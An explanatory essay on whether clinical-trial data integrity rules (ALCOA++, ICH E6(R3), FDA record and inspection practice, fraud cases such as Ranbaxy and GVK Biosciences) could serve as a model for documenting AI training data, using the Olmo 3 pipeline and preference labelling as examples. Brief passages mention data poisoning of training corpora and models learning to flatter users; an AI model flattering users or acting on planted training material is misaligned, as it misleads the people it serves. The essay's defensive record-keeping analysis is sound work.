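# Clinical trial data integrity rules as a model for documenting AI training data

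## How trial data and AI training data come into being

In a clinical trial, doctors give people a treatment and record what happens to them, to find out whether the treatment works and what harm it does. Drug regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in the European Union, rely on those records when they decide whether a company may sell a drug. Because regulators do not examine the patients themselves, they demand data integrity, meaning that the data stay complete, consistent and accurate over their whole life and that records show this. A trial can have data integrity and still reach a false conclusion, for example because it measured the wrong thing.

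AI developers also work with recorded data, and with far more of it. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns in two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, it learns to predict text and other data that its developer gathered mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from smaller sets that people or other models made for the purpose, such as sample answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. When a model misbehaves, people ask much the same questions as a trial inspector: where an item came from, who altered it, and when. Drug regulators have decades of practice at getting answers. Before asking whether their methods would transfer, this section follows a few items from beginning to end.

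### A blood-pressure reading

In a hypothetical trial of a new drug for high blood pressure, the company that organises and pays for the trial is the sponsor. The sponsor recruits clinics, and at each clinic a doctor, called the investigator, is responsible for how the trial runs. Many sponsors also hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to do part of the work, such as running the database or visiting the clinics. Under EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of the international standard for running trials, the sponsor remains ultimately responsible for the reliability of the data, whatever tasks it hands over.

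Before anyone enrols, the sponsor writes a protocol, a plan that fixes what the clinics will measure, when and how. At a week-eight visit, for example, a nurse takes a participant's blood pressure, and the device shows 152 over 94. The clinic must then enter that reading on the case report form, usually electronic, which it uses to send the sponsor all the data the protocol requires on each participant.

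Source data is the first permanent record of an observation, and which record that is depends on how the observation reaches the trial's case report form. FDA's *Electronic Source Data in Clinical Investigations* (2013) gives blood pressure as an example. If a nurse types the reading directly into the form, the form is the source. The form is also the source if the device transmits the reading automatically, but the device then counts as the originator. If the nurse writes the reading on paper and copies it over later, the paper is the source, and the clinic has to keep it for inspectors. If the reading first goes into the hospital's electronic health record, that record is the source.

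Whichever of these routes a value takes to the form, FDA asks for three identifiers with it: who or what originated it, the date and time of entry, and the participant it belongs to. The form identifies the participant only by a code, which only the investigator can trace back to a name. These identifiers are metadata, and EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) calls data without metadata meaningless. EMA also expects all trial data to have ten properties, known by the acronym ALCOA++. One of them is that every entry can be attributed to the person or system that generated it.

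If the nurse typed 125 instead of 152, the form's automatic checks for impossible values would miss the error, because 125 is an ordinary blood pressure. The next check is done by a monitor, whom the sponsor or the CRO assigns to check on the clinic and who takes no part in treating participants there. Monitors compare reported values with the source data, which is called source data verification. They may check only a sample, concentrating on the values that matter most, which in this trial include blood pressure. If the nurse wrote 152 on paper first, the monitor can find the mismatch. If she typed 125 directly into the form, the form is the source, and there may be nothing to compare it with.

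Once someone spots the error, only the investigator or the investigator's staff may correct it, and the old value must stay visible. An audit trail, a secure, time-stamped log that the computer generates, records the change from 125 to 152, who made it and why. The sponsor may not alter the figure without the investigator's authorisation. The sponsor may also never have exclusive control of the data, because EMA wants every figure the sponsor holds to be verifiable against a copy the sponsor does not control.

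The investigator signs off the clinic's data at milestones set by the sponsor. Before the final analysis, the sponsor restricts editing, ideally before anyone knows which participants got the drug. The statisticians then analyse the data according to a plan they wrote for the purpose. If the participant's upper reading was 168 at the start of the trial, it has fallen by 16 points. The statisticians average these changes across everyone on the drug and across everyone on the placebo, then subtract one average from the other. Her reading is now one of hundreds, but EMA requires the sponsor to keep each transformation traceable and to retain the programs behind the published results, so that the average can be traced back to the original cuff readings.

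The sponsor reports the results to the regulator and, for FDA, also submits the data in the formats specified in the agency's current *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026). According to a trade summary, *FDA's Technical Conformance Guide for Study Data*, these include one model for tabulating the data as collected and another for the data sets that the statisticians analyse. The regulator's inspectors may examine records and premises at the clinic, the sponsor or the CRO. For example, an inspector can pick one blood pressure reading from the submitted file and ask the clinic for the paper record. A sponsor can also hire auditors, but they answer to the sponsor.

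*Insights Informing Strategies for Optimizing the Collection of Clinical Trial Data* (Getz, Botto and colleagues, 2025) puts the average for a phase III protocol, a large late-stage trial, at 5.9 million data points, 67% more than in 2020. TransCelerate BioPharma (2025), the drug-industry group that took part in the study, reports averages of 929,203 in 2012, 3,560,201 in 2020 and 5,957,122 in 2025. These counts are less certain than the exact digits suggest, because the researchers tried two methods that they expected to agree and got different results. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2026) reports about 4.9 million data points for an average late-stage trial with 737 patients at 106 sites in 13 countries, or some 6,600 per patient. Five or six million is a reasonable estimate for a large trial.

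### A web page

The reading became evidence for a claim about a drug. Training data are used to build a product, and most of them were created for another purpose. For example, a hospital might publish a page to teach patients how to measure their blood pressure at home.

A web page enters AI training data through a crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit, runs software that copies web pages and records each one's address and time of capture. The organisation publishes the copies in large snapshots. One of the fullest accounts of what happens next is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with their training data. The developers started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, running up to the end of 2024.

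A program first extracts the readable text from the page's code. Rule-based filters then remove some pages. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, they remove pages at addresses on a blocklist for spam and adult content, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier then removes pages that do not appear to be in English. No person reads the hospital's page during these steps.

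Deduplication comes next, because repeated crawls and copycat sites produce many copies of the same text. The Olmo 3 developers removed duplicates in three rounds. First, they computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of every document's text and removed exact copies. Second, they looked for near-copies using MinHash, a technique that gives similar documents similar signatures, and then measured the true overlap between documents in each cluster of suspected copies (the number of text fragments two documents share, divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two combined). Third, they searched the documents for passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly, and cut the repeats while leaving at least one copy in the corpus.

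| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| As crawled | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

A trial monitor would be uneasy that the developers kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster of near-copies, because a trial keeps the first record. The monitor would also be uneasy that the hospital's page may lose its long standard disclaimer if the same text appears on the hospital's other pages. But there are good reasons to remove repeated text. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a drop-down menu of month names that recurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl and was exposed only by exact string matching.

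The developers then have to decide how much of each part of the remaining pool to use. For Olmo 3, they sorted the web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality grades, making 480 bins. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each did on a set of test tasks, fitted a statistical model to the results and solved for the mixture with the best predicted score. Depending on its bin, the hospital's page might be left out, included once or included several times. Repetition is heaviest in a separate set of web pages on mathematics, which grows from 21.4 million documents in the pool to 95.5 million in the final mix.

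Then, in the training run, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability *p* to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Its error is −ln *p*, which is 1.39 if *p* is 25% and 0.69 if *p* is 50%. The training software adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce this error. Each adjustment of the larger Olmo 3 model averages over about 8 million tokens, or some 5,000 documents of average length, so no weight belongs to the hospital's page the way a cell in the trial database belongs to the participant.

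The final Olmo 3 mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents, including repeats, and about 76% of the tokens came from general web pages. Among other openly documented runs, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion tokens after a similar sequence of extraction, rule-based filtering, deduplication and filtering by models, and the Index model used 2.8 trillion. Olmo 3 has roughly a million tokens, or about 650 documents, for each data point in a phase III trial. Reading each document for one second would take more than 120 years.

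Often the developer who trains the model did not filter the data either. *OPEN-1B: A Fully Auditable Training Run* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. Its developers combined four public datasets, relied on the original makers' cleaning, and added three light filters. They did not deduplicate across the datasets, so a page that appears in two of them is in the training data twice. Even the Olmo 3 developers, who publish their mix, describe the released version as a reconstruction of what the training run sampled.

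### A preference label

Fine-tuning data look more like trial data because people make them deliberately, following instructions. In one common form, the developer writes guidelines for labellers on what makes an answer good, and an outside firm often recruits the labellers, a role similar to a CRO's. A labeller then sees a question, such as whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and two answers from the model. One says yes without qualification. The labeller picks the other, which warns that ibuprofen can weaken some of these drugs and suggests asking a pharmacist.

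The developer stores the question, both answers and the choice. A careful developer also stores a code identifying the labeller, the time, the version of the guidelines and the version of the model that wrote the answers. In many pipelines a second model makes the choice, so the label is synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model.

Developers can use the labels to train a separate scoring model, which gives any answer *A* a number *r*(*A*). Training fits these numbers to the labellers' choices, assuming that the chance of preferring *B* to *A* is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for *B* gives 73%. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation instead raises the probability of the chosen answer relative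 to the rejected one, without a scoring model. Olmo 3's developers used reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, along with plain training on sample answers. In each method, a labeller's choice about ibuprofen also affects the model's answers to questions no labeller saw, and so does a bad instruction in the labelling guidelines.

### Why anyone wants records of training data

Copyright and privacy are the oldest reasons to record what a training corpus contains. An author who suspects that a developer trained on her book can do little to confirm it unless someone can establish what the corpus held. The same is true of a patient whose medical file leaked onto the web. Some developers try to keep such material out. *OPEN-1B* included code only if it was permissively licensed, and the web pipeline in *K2-V2* (2025) has a step that removes personal information. The Olmo 3 developers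 had a model look for sensitive personal details in academic PDFs, then asked whether that type of document was meant for the public. A bank statement showing a name and employer was therefore removed, while a conference paper showing the same details was kept. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that point, and outsiders could not check those decisions without a record of which ones they were.

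Another reason is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in training data to change how the model behaves. Knowing where each item came from would help a developer find the rest of the planted material and warn others who had used the same source. Models also pick up unwanted habits without an attacker, such as flattering the user, and a developer investigating such a habit needs to be able to find the labels that taught it.

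If the questions in a benchmark, a standard test for models, also appear in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization. The Olmo 3 developers held four benchmarks back until release. That guards against tuning a model to those benchmarks, but it cannot rule out that the questions were already in the crawled data. Checking for them requires searching the corpus, which is possible only if someone has kept it.

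Which of the record-keeping duties in a clinical trial would still do their job if developers had to apply them to training data?

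## What data integrity means in drug regulation

Regulators state these duties as a list of properties that data should have. The oldest version has five, known by the acronym ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. In *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA*, Woollen (2010) recalls moving from field investigations to FDA headquarters in the early 1990s, giving many more talks, and running out of room on one slide. Woollen used the aluminium company's name as a private reminder because it was easy to remember. Listeners kept asking what it meant, and the term stuck.

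Woollen takes no credit for the properties, which were already in FDA regulations. The fullest set was in the 1978 rules on good laboratory practice, which cover laboratory studies without human participants. Laboratory staff had to record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", sign and date every entry, and keep the original entry readable after any change. According to the trade magazine Spectroscopy, an EMA publication on electronic source data later added four properties: complete, consistent, enduring and available. In its 2023 guideline on computerised systems, EMA added a tenth, traceable, and called the set ALCOA++.

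The table condenses EMA's definition of each property. The example records come from a visit in the hypothetical blood-pressure trial, when the nurse's cuff shows 152 over 94.

| Property | What EMA asks for | A record that meets it | A record that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The metadata identify the person or system that generated the data and, for critical data, the device | The entry carries the nurse's own username and the cuff's serial number | Three nurses share the login "clinic4" |
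| Legible | People can read the data in their original context and can fully reverse any compression, encryption or coding | The form stores arm position as "2", and the clinic keeps the list on which 2 means "left arm" | The form stores "2", and nobody can find the list |
| Contemporaneous | A person or system captures the data at the time of the observation, and the metadata hold the times of observation and storage | The nurse measures at 10:02 and saves at 10:03, by a clock that staff cannot reset | The nurse fills in Monday's readings from memory on Friday |
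| Original | The data are the first capture of the observation, or a certified copy of it | The clinic keeps the worksheet on which the nurse first wrote the reading | The nurse copies out a neat version and throws the first one away |
| Accurate | The data correctly represent the observation and stay correct through coding and transfer | The cuff shows 152 over 94, and so does the form | The form shows 125 over 94 |
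| Complete | The data, metadata and audit trail are enough to reconstruct the event | The form holds all three readings from the visit | The form holds only the lowest of the three |
| Consistent | Definitions and handling stay the same throughout the data's life, and checks catch contradictions | Every clinic measures seated participants | One clinic measures them standing and uses the same field |
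| Enduring | The data stay intact for the whole retention period | The clinic keeps backups and tests that it can restore them | The only copy is a thermal printout, which fades |
| Available when needed | Reviewers can readily get at the data at any point in their life | An inspector gets read-only access on request | The data sit on a retired server that nobody can open |
| Traceable | Reviewers can follow every change, the original stays visible, and an explanation accompanies the change where necessary | The record shows 125, then 152, with the name, time and reason | 152 simply replaces 125 |

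These definitions allow for data that machines produce. EMA asks that data be attributable "to the person and/or system generating the data", so a reading taken directly from an electronic blood pressure cuff must be traceable to a device but not to a named person. EMA also accepts that clinics cannot always keep unprocessed data. The cuff calculates a reading such as 152 over 94 from the pressure changes it senses, and the clinic normally keeps only the result. EMA allows this if the processing is an integral part of the device, the device's description makes this clear, and the processing can be validated. Its general principle is to process source data "as little as possible and as much as necessary". Both concessions matter to anyone who wants to apply the rules to training data, because programs handle almost all of it.

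A certified copy can also replace an original. It is a copy that a person or a validated process has verified as holding the same information, including the metadata. One of EMA's difficult cases is a web page, because what the reader sees depends on the browser, the window size and which active content is switched on.

### Which text governs what

People often quote several texts on data integrity as if they were one. They cover different activities, and only some of them are binding.

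The binding American rule on electronic records is Part 11 of title 21 of the federal regulations. FDA published it on 20 March 1997, according to *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* in eCFR, the regulations' online edition. Other regulations determine which records a company must keep, and Part 11 applies when the company keeps them on a computer. Under eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, the company must validate the system, limit access to authorised people and use audit trails. It must keep each audit trail at least as long as the record it describes and let FDA review and copy it.

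The main text for trials is the guideline ICH E6. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree common standards, approved the first version in 1996. It amended the guideline in 2016 and endorsed the third revision, E6(R3), on 6 January 2025. The revision took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025. ICH endorsed an addition, Annex 2, on 3 June 2026, and it takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. Annex 2 covers topics including remote data collection and the use of real-world data, which are health data collected for purposes such as care or billing and later reused in a trial. The consolidated text published by EMA defines data integrity by eight criteria, the original five plus complete, secure and reliable. EMA's ten-property guideline from 2023 supports the revision with more technical detail.

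FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) covers drug manufacturing, though it often comes up in discussions of trial data. It is non-binding guidance on following current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the binding rules on how companies make drugs. It calls for data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA), and its examples would apply equally well in a clinic. A shared login makes it impossible to tell who did what. Staff may not write data on a piece of paper, copy them into the permanent notebook and throw the paper away.

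### From first entry to archive

Section 4 of E6(R3), on data governance, is new. *Data Governance*, a slide presentation by Bregnhøj, a Danish regulator who helped draft the revision, describes the section as guidance for both investigators and sponsors. Section 4.2 covers data from capture to destruction.

Systems must document the first entry and every later change or deletion, with a reason where appropriate. Deletions are easy to overlook when a company builds a database. *ICH E6 (R3) Draft* (Grandinetti, Rastegar and Fisher, 2024), a joint presentation by American, Canadian and British regulators, describes one system whose audit trail did not show deletions. A reviewer using such a system could see edits to readings but could miss that a reading had been removed.

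Nobody may disable the audit trail. Under EMA's guideline, if an administrator can switch it off, doing so must automatically create a log entry. The trail may be edited only in rare circumstances, and the responsible party must log the edit and its justification. ICH's example is personal information entered by mistake. Grandinetti and colleagues describe such a case, in which a trial database held participants' full dates of birth, hospital numbers and home postcodes, although the participants had agreed only to the use of coded data. The details were also in the audit trail, and the remedies included running scripts to edit it.

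Before the final analysis, the sponsor must finish preparing the data by procedures it specified in advance, and document that it did so. This can include reconciling databases, correcting errors and dealing with departures from the protocol. The sponsor then restricts editing, because once people learn who received the drug (unblinding), someone could choose corrections for their effect on the result. E6(R3) therefore allows later changes only in exceptional circumstances. The investigator must authorise them, the audit trail must show them, and the sponsor must disclose them in the trial report. Grandinetti and colleagues describe a case in which more than 700 queries were still open at the final analysis, including some about adverse events and participants' eligibility. The sponsor had to assess the impact of the open queries before the British regulator could rely on the data.

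After the analysis, the data and their metadata stay in an archive, where people can retrieve and read them, until the applicable rules allow their destruction. EMA treats a loss of integrity before then as equivalent to losing the data. The effort each of these duties deserves depends on how much the data matter to participants' safety and the trial's result, and Bregnhøj describes that importance as a spectrum.

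### One wrong entry

Suppose that on 3 March 2026 the nurse measures 152 over 94 at 10:02 and writes it on a paper worksheet. Seven minutes later she types 125 into the form's field for the upper reading. Two days later a monitor compares the form with the worksheet and queries the value. The audit trail for that field would look something like this:

| Time (UTC) | User and role | Action | Old value | New value | Reason |
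|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:09 | k.osei, nurse | First entry | none | 125 | none needed |
| 5 March, 14:20 | m.lind, monitor | Query | 125 | 125 | Worksheet shows 152 |
| 5 March, 15:05 | k.osei, nurse | Correction | 125 | 152 | Digits swapped when typing; corrected from worksheet |
| 5 March, 16:30 | r.haas, investigator | Sign-off | 152 | 152 | Reviewed |

This participant's upper reading was 168 at the start of the trial, so the error turned a fall of 16 points into a fall of 43. In a group of 300 people, that would have raised the average fall by 0.09 points, which is unlikely to matter. But if a clinic had made similar errors for many participants on the drug, the drug would have looked more effective than it was.

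An inspector can tell from these rows that someone using the nurse's account entered 125 on the day of the visit and changed it two days later, after a query, for a reason that matches the worksheet. She can also see whether the correction came before the sponsor closed the data for analysis, and she can compare the sponsor's copy with the clinic's.

She cannot establish from these rows that the nurse measured anything. If the nurse had skipped the measurement, written 148 over 92 on the worksheet at the proper time and copied it correctly, the record would still look flawless. The invented reading would not meet EMA's definition of accurate, because it represents no observation. Someone using a borrowed password would also leave a flawless record, but under the wrong name. EMA suggests looking for indirect signs, such as abnormal values or entries at odd hours, but a careful fabricator can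 avoid these.

If a badly calibrated cuff shows 152 when the true pressure is 140, and everyone records 152 promptly and correctly, the data can have all ten properties and still be wrong. EMA asks for the date of the device's last calibration in the metadata, which helps an investigator notice the problem but does not correct the reading. In practice, much of what counts as accuracy under ALCOA is agreement between records. Woollen observes that the 1978 laboratory rules only imply accuracy, and come closest to stating it when they require the reported results to reflect the raw data.

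### Integrity and its neighbours

Quality is the term people most often use interchangeably with integrity, and Woollen called the ALCOA properties "elements of data quality". Later writers have tried to separate the two. *Data Quality Equation Theory*, a blog post from the pharmaceutical industry society ISPE, defines quality as the sum of integrity and data management, meaning the controls that maintain integrity. In E6(R3), quality depends on whether the information is good enough, and whether there is enough of it, to support the decision. A trial that measured blood pressure perfectly in only twelve people could have complete integrity and still be useless for judging the drug.

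Provenance, meaning where data came from and what was done to them, is one part of integrity. The attributable, original and traceable properties cover most of provenance. A laboratory file may have fully documented provenance and still lack a third of its rows because someone exported it before the tests were finished. Outsiders may most want to know the provenance of a training corpus, but a developer could document every source and still lose track of which documents it ended up using.

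Security keeps unauthorised people away from the data. It supports integrity, and E6(R3) includes it in the definition, but it would not have stopped the nurse who typed 125, who was authorised to use the system. An intruder who copies a trial database without altering it commits a serious breach of confidentiality, but the readings remain as reliable as before.

Integrity does not require public disclosure either. Trial participants agree that monitors, auditors and inspectors may see their records directly, and the sponsor otherwise keeps their identities confidential. The public normally gets the results, which E6(R3) expects the sponsor to publish. A confidential AI training corpus can likewise, in principle, be a complete record. A published corpus can still be an imperfect one, as with the public Olmo 3 mix, which is only a reconstruction. Whether developers should keep records and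 whether they should publish them are therefore separate questions.

### Evidence or ingredient

Blood-pressure readings from a trial are evidence for the claim that a drug works, whereas developers use training data to make the model itself. Developers mostly cite tests of the finished model to show that it is capable or safe. On this view, a training corpus corresponds to the materials in a drug factory, and the records to imitate are those that manufacturers keep of their ingredients.

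When a drug manufacturer receives a shipment of an ingredient, such as the common tablet filler lactose, it must record the supplier, the quantity, the date of receipt and, if known, the supplier's lot number, according to the regulation reproduced by LegalFix. A lot is a quantity with uniform character and quality within set limits. Under the definitions in eCFR, a product's lot number must be a code from which someone can determine its complete manufacturing and distribution history. The manufacturer may not use the lactose until it has sampled, tested or examined the lot and its quality unit has released the lot, under eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*.

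The manufacturer also needs a master record, which is essentially the product's recipe. It lists every component and its weight, the expected yield, and the limits beyond which a discrepancy needs investigation. It is meant to keep batches uniform, according to eCFR's *Master production and control records*. Workers complete a batch record each time they make the product. Under eCFR's *Batch production and control records*, this includes the dates, the equipment, the specific lot of every component, the weights, the test results, the actual yield, and the people who performed and checked each significant step. If a machine performed the step, the record must identify the person who checked it. This is stricter than EMA's approach, which allows trial data to be attributed to a system.

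The manufacturer must be able to connect these records. FindLaw's *Component, drug product container, closure, and labeling records* reproduces the rule that the manufacturer must reconcile the use of each ingredient lot in enough detail to find every drug batch associated with it. If lactose lot 17 is contaminated, the manufacturer might find from the inventory that it went into batches 4, 9 and 12, and from the distribution records who received them. Under the manufacturing rules in eCFR, the investigation must extend to other batches and products that may be associated with the failure, even if the company has already shipped them. The manufacturer can also start with a patient who fell ill and trace the batch she took, then every lot in it. According to eCFR, the manufacturer must keep component records for at least a year after the expiry date in most cases, and have them ready for inspection.

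Clinical trials already use both kinds of record. The blood-pressure readings have an audit trail, while the tablets have delivery and return records with quantities, batch numbers and expiry dates. Under E6(R3), the sponsor should also keep enough of the product to test it again if necessary.

One reason to treat training data as an ingredient is that developers who discover planted pages in a dataset need to know which models they trained on it. They can identify those models from lot records, even if nobody knows who wrote the pages. The bookkeeping is also manageable. For Olmo 3, it would mean listing 104 Common Crawl snapshots instead of writing a history for each of 252.6 billion documents.

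Removing spam or a leaked medical file from a training corpus is also much more like rejecting a bad lot in a factory than like dropping an inconvenient patient from a trial. The Olmo 3 developers kept 9.7 billion of those web documents, less than 4%. E6(R3) requires a trial sponsor to set exclusion criteria in advance and document why it left out any data point, so discarding 96% of its readings would need extensive justification. Trial participants in the EU do not have the usual right to have their data erased, since erasure could bias the safety results. In a factory, rejecting material is a normal outcome of testing, and the manufacturer has to record what became of it. The legal definition of a component also suggests a parallel with training data, because in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) it includes ingredients that may not appear in the finished drug, and a model keeps few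 of its training documents word for word.

The comparison is weaker where the manufacturing rules depend on uniformity. A chemist can judge a lot of well-mixed lactose from a sample, but a developer can learn little about rare pages in a crawl from a sample of its pages. If an attacker planted 1,000 pages among the 9.7 billion, a developer who examined a million pages at random would have only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing any of them. Lactose also has agreed tests for identity and purity, but no comparable specification exists for a good document. A manufacturer can make a new batch with clean lactose, while a developer who uses lot records to trace a bad dataset to a finished model may still have to repeat an expensive training run.

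Some training data are also much closer to evidence than lactose is. A preference label records what a particular person judged at a particular moment, so "attributable" and "contemporaneous" apply to it almost as they do to the nurse's reading. A corpus becomes evidence whenever a developer makes a claim about it, for example that it contains no benchmark questions or only permissively licensed code. Drug regulators have begun to ask for trial-style documentation of training data when AI generates or analyses evidence about drugs. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), drawn up with FDA, call for traceable and verifiable documentation of data sources and processing steps, in line with the good-practice rules for drugs. If a sponsor used a model to judge which participants had suffered a heart attack, the model's training data would bear on the trial's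 result. The principles don't cover a general-purpose chatbot used for other things, so the duty depends on how the model is used.

The ingredient reading therefore suits web text better than it suits labels. But ALCOA is still relevant to web text, because it applies to the records about an ingredient. Lactose itself doesn't have to be attributable or contemporaneous, but the log of who tested it, when, and with what result does. FDA's 2018 guidance applies the ALCOA properties to such factory records. It also prohibits testing different samples until one passes. If a company has a sound scientific reason to invalidate a result, the original result still stays in the batch record, along with the investigation that justified setting it aside. The company must keep a failed test result even if it discards the lactose.

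For training data, this would mean that a hospital's web page could be anonymous, undated and medically wrong without breaking any record-keeping rule. The developer's log would have to meet the ten properties when recording which snapshot the page came from, which filter version processed it, and, if the filter removed it, when and why.

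## Inspections of trial records and what they have caught and missed

Drug companies keep such logs partly because officials may ask to see them. US law allows FDA staff to enter places that take part in drug research and to inspect and copy their records, and in 2022 Congress specified what this covers. According to FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025), clinics, sponsors and CROs must give inspectors access to their paper and electronic records, the computer systems that hold or process them, and the relevant rooms and equipment. A company cannot withhold a record because it is confidential. The law lets FDA read trade secrets but limits what it may disclose.

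FDA also inspects abroad, using nearly the same procedure. A laboratory in Mumbai has a strong reason to admit American inspectors because its clients want to sell drugs in the United States. Foreign companies that ignore FDA also risk a warning letter. In June 2026 the agency sent one to a company in Brazil that had not answered a written request for records, according to *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

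### How FDA picks a clinic

An inspection usually starts with a company's application to sell a drug. GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that 77% of FDA's inspections of clinical research on drugs from October 2011 to March 2023 supported the review of an application. The others were routine surveillance, mostly of the ethics boards that approve trials, or responses to tips. FDA's drug centre receives 600 to 800 referrals a year, mostly reports that ethics boards have to file, with a few from whistleblowers. FDA gives priority to those that suggest fabricated data or harm to participants.

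No law requires FDA to inspect any particular trial, and the agency keeps no complete register of the people who run trials. One partial database lists more than 350,000 investigators since the 1990s, many of whom took part in only one study. FDA therefore chooses whom to inspect from the names in each application. For a new drug, software ranks the clinics on 23 risk factors, including how many participants each enrolled, its results, how many serious side effects it reported and whether anyone has complained about it. Reviewers then generally choose three to five clinics. For an application based on one trial with 106 clinics, the average CTTI reports, that would be 3% to 5% of the clinics.

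The FDA normally calls ahead so that the right staff and records will be there, but it can arrive unannounced if a warning might compromise the inspection. The trial is generally over by the time inspectors arrive, so they can only judge whether its data are credible.

### From observation to sanction

If the inspector finds objectionable conditions, she can list them on a Form 483 and hand it to the clinic's management at the end of the visit. The clinic does not have to reply, but FDA generally considers any reply it receives within 15 working days before deciding what to do. For drug trials, officials at FDA's drug centre then read her report and classify the inspection. "No action indicated" means she found nothing significant. "Voluntary action indicated" means she found problems and FDA leaves the clinic to fix them. "Official action indicated" means the problems are serious enough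 for FDA to act.

FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* covers every research inspection the agency classified in the year to September 2024, including those for medical devices and veterinary drugs.

| Subject of the inspection | Total | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigators | 609 | 484 | 110 | 15 |
| Studies comparing versions of a drug (bioequivalence) | 137 | 73 | 63 | 1 |
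| Sponsors and CROs | 99 | 83 | 15 | 1 |
| Ethics boards | 86 | 78 | 6 | 2 |
| Reporting of side effects after approval | 77 | 61 | 16 | 0 |
| Laboratories doing non-clinical safety studies | 44 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Risk-management programmes for approved drugs | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Investigators who are their own sponsors | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 1,076 | 816 | 238 | 22 |

Three-quarters of the inspections led to no action, and 2% led to the most serious rating. The most common faults at clinics were departures from the protocol and inadequate records. The pace of inspections has held since then. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, a law firm's summary, counts more than 1,000 inspections in fiscal 2025, based on incomplete figures for the year. It also reports that all ten of the programme's warning letters in 2025 went to investigators rather than to the companies that hired them.

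A warning letter is public and describes what the recipient must correct. FDA can go further and, after offering a hearing, disqualify an investigator who has repeatedly or deliberately broken the rules. A disqualified investigator loses access to experimental drugs. FDA can also issue an import alert, which lets border staff hold a foreign firm's products without examining each shipment. For the worst conduct, it can ask the Justice Department to prosecute.

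Companies have most to fear from FDA declining to rely on their data, though this sounds milder than other sanctions. A sponsor has to show that its drug works, so FDA can exclude a clinic's results without proving fraud or even rating the inspection as serious. GAO cites a preliminary FDA analysis of applications for brand-name drugs that had inspections from fiscal 2015 to 2019. In 21% of those applications, reviewers recommended steps such as excluding data or asking for more information before the agency decided.

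For a generic drug, this refusal can remove the whole case for approval. Its maker does not repeat the large trials, but typically submits one or two bioequivalence studies, which test whether the copy delivers the same amount of drug into the body at the same rate as the original. Usually, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both versions at different times, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood. Analysts compare peak concentration and total exposure, and regulators generally accept the copy if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy's average to the original's lies between 80% and 125%. A single CRO may have produced every number in the study, and it may have worked for dozens of other companies. Most of the big enforcement cases concern such firms.

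The EU reaches the same result through a referral. Any member state can ask EMA to review medicines that share a problem. EMA's committee of national experts gives an opinion, and the European Commission turns that opinion into a decision that binds every member state. The Commission can suspend a medicine that has been on sale for years until its owner supplies new data.

### Frauds that insiders revealed

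Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug makers, is the best-known case, although it concerned factories more than trials. Manufacturers store samples of each drug and test them at fixed intervals to show that the drug keeps its strength until its expiry date. Ranbaxy admitted reporting false dates for such tests in filings to FDA in 2006 and 2007. It had run some tests weeks or months late, and others only days apart when they should have been months apart. In data-integrity terms, the records were not contemporaneous. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties, the Justice Department announced.

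The source was Dinesh Thakur, a former executive who approached FDA in 2005 and later received about $48.6 million from the settlement. The company pleaded guilty eight years after his tip. During the first two of those years, it filed the false reports that it later admitted to. FDA acted before the plea by issuing an import alert in 2008 on more than 30 of the company's drugs. The charges did not require proof that any patient was harmed.

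An employee's complaint also led to the case against Cetero Research, a Houston CRO, which FDA made public in 2011. On about 1,900 occasions between 2005 and 2009, the laboratory's records named technicians as having processed samples when they were not there. This is one of the few cases in which the rule that every entry must be attributable worked as intended, because the records carried names and dates that someone could check against who had been at work.

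### Frauds that inspectors found on site

French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences, a CRO in Hyderabad, in 2014 and found that staff had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms. EMA concluded that this had gone on for at least five years and involved enough staff to cast doubt on all the site's work. The electrocardiograms were safety checks and were not used to calculate bioequivalence, so the false records did not themselves show that any generic was inferior. EMA still reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines. It found adequate data from elsewhere for over 300 and, in January 2015, recommended suspending about 700. It reported no evidence of harm or lack of effect. India's government objected strongly and postponed a round of trade talks with the EU.

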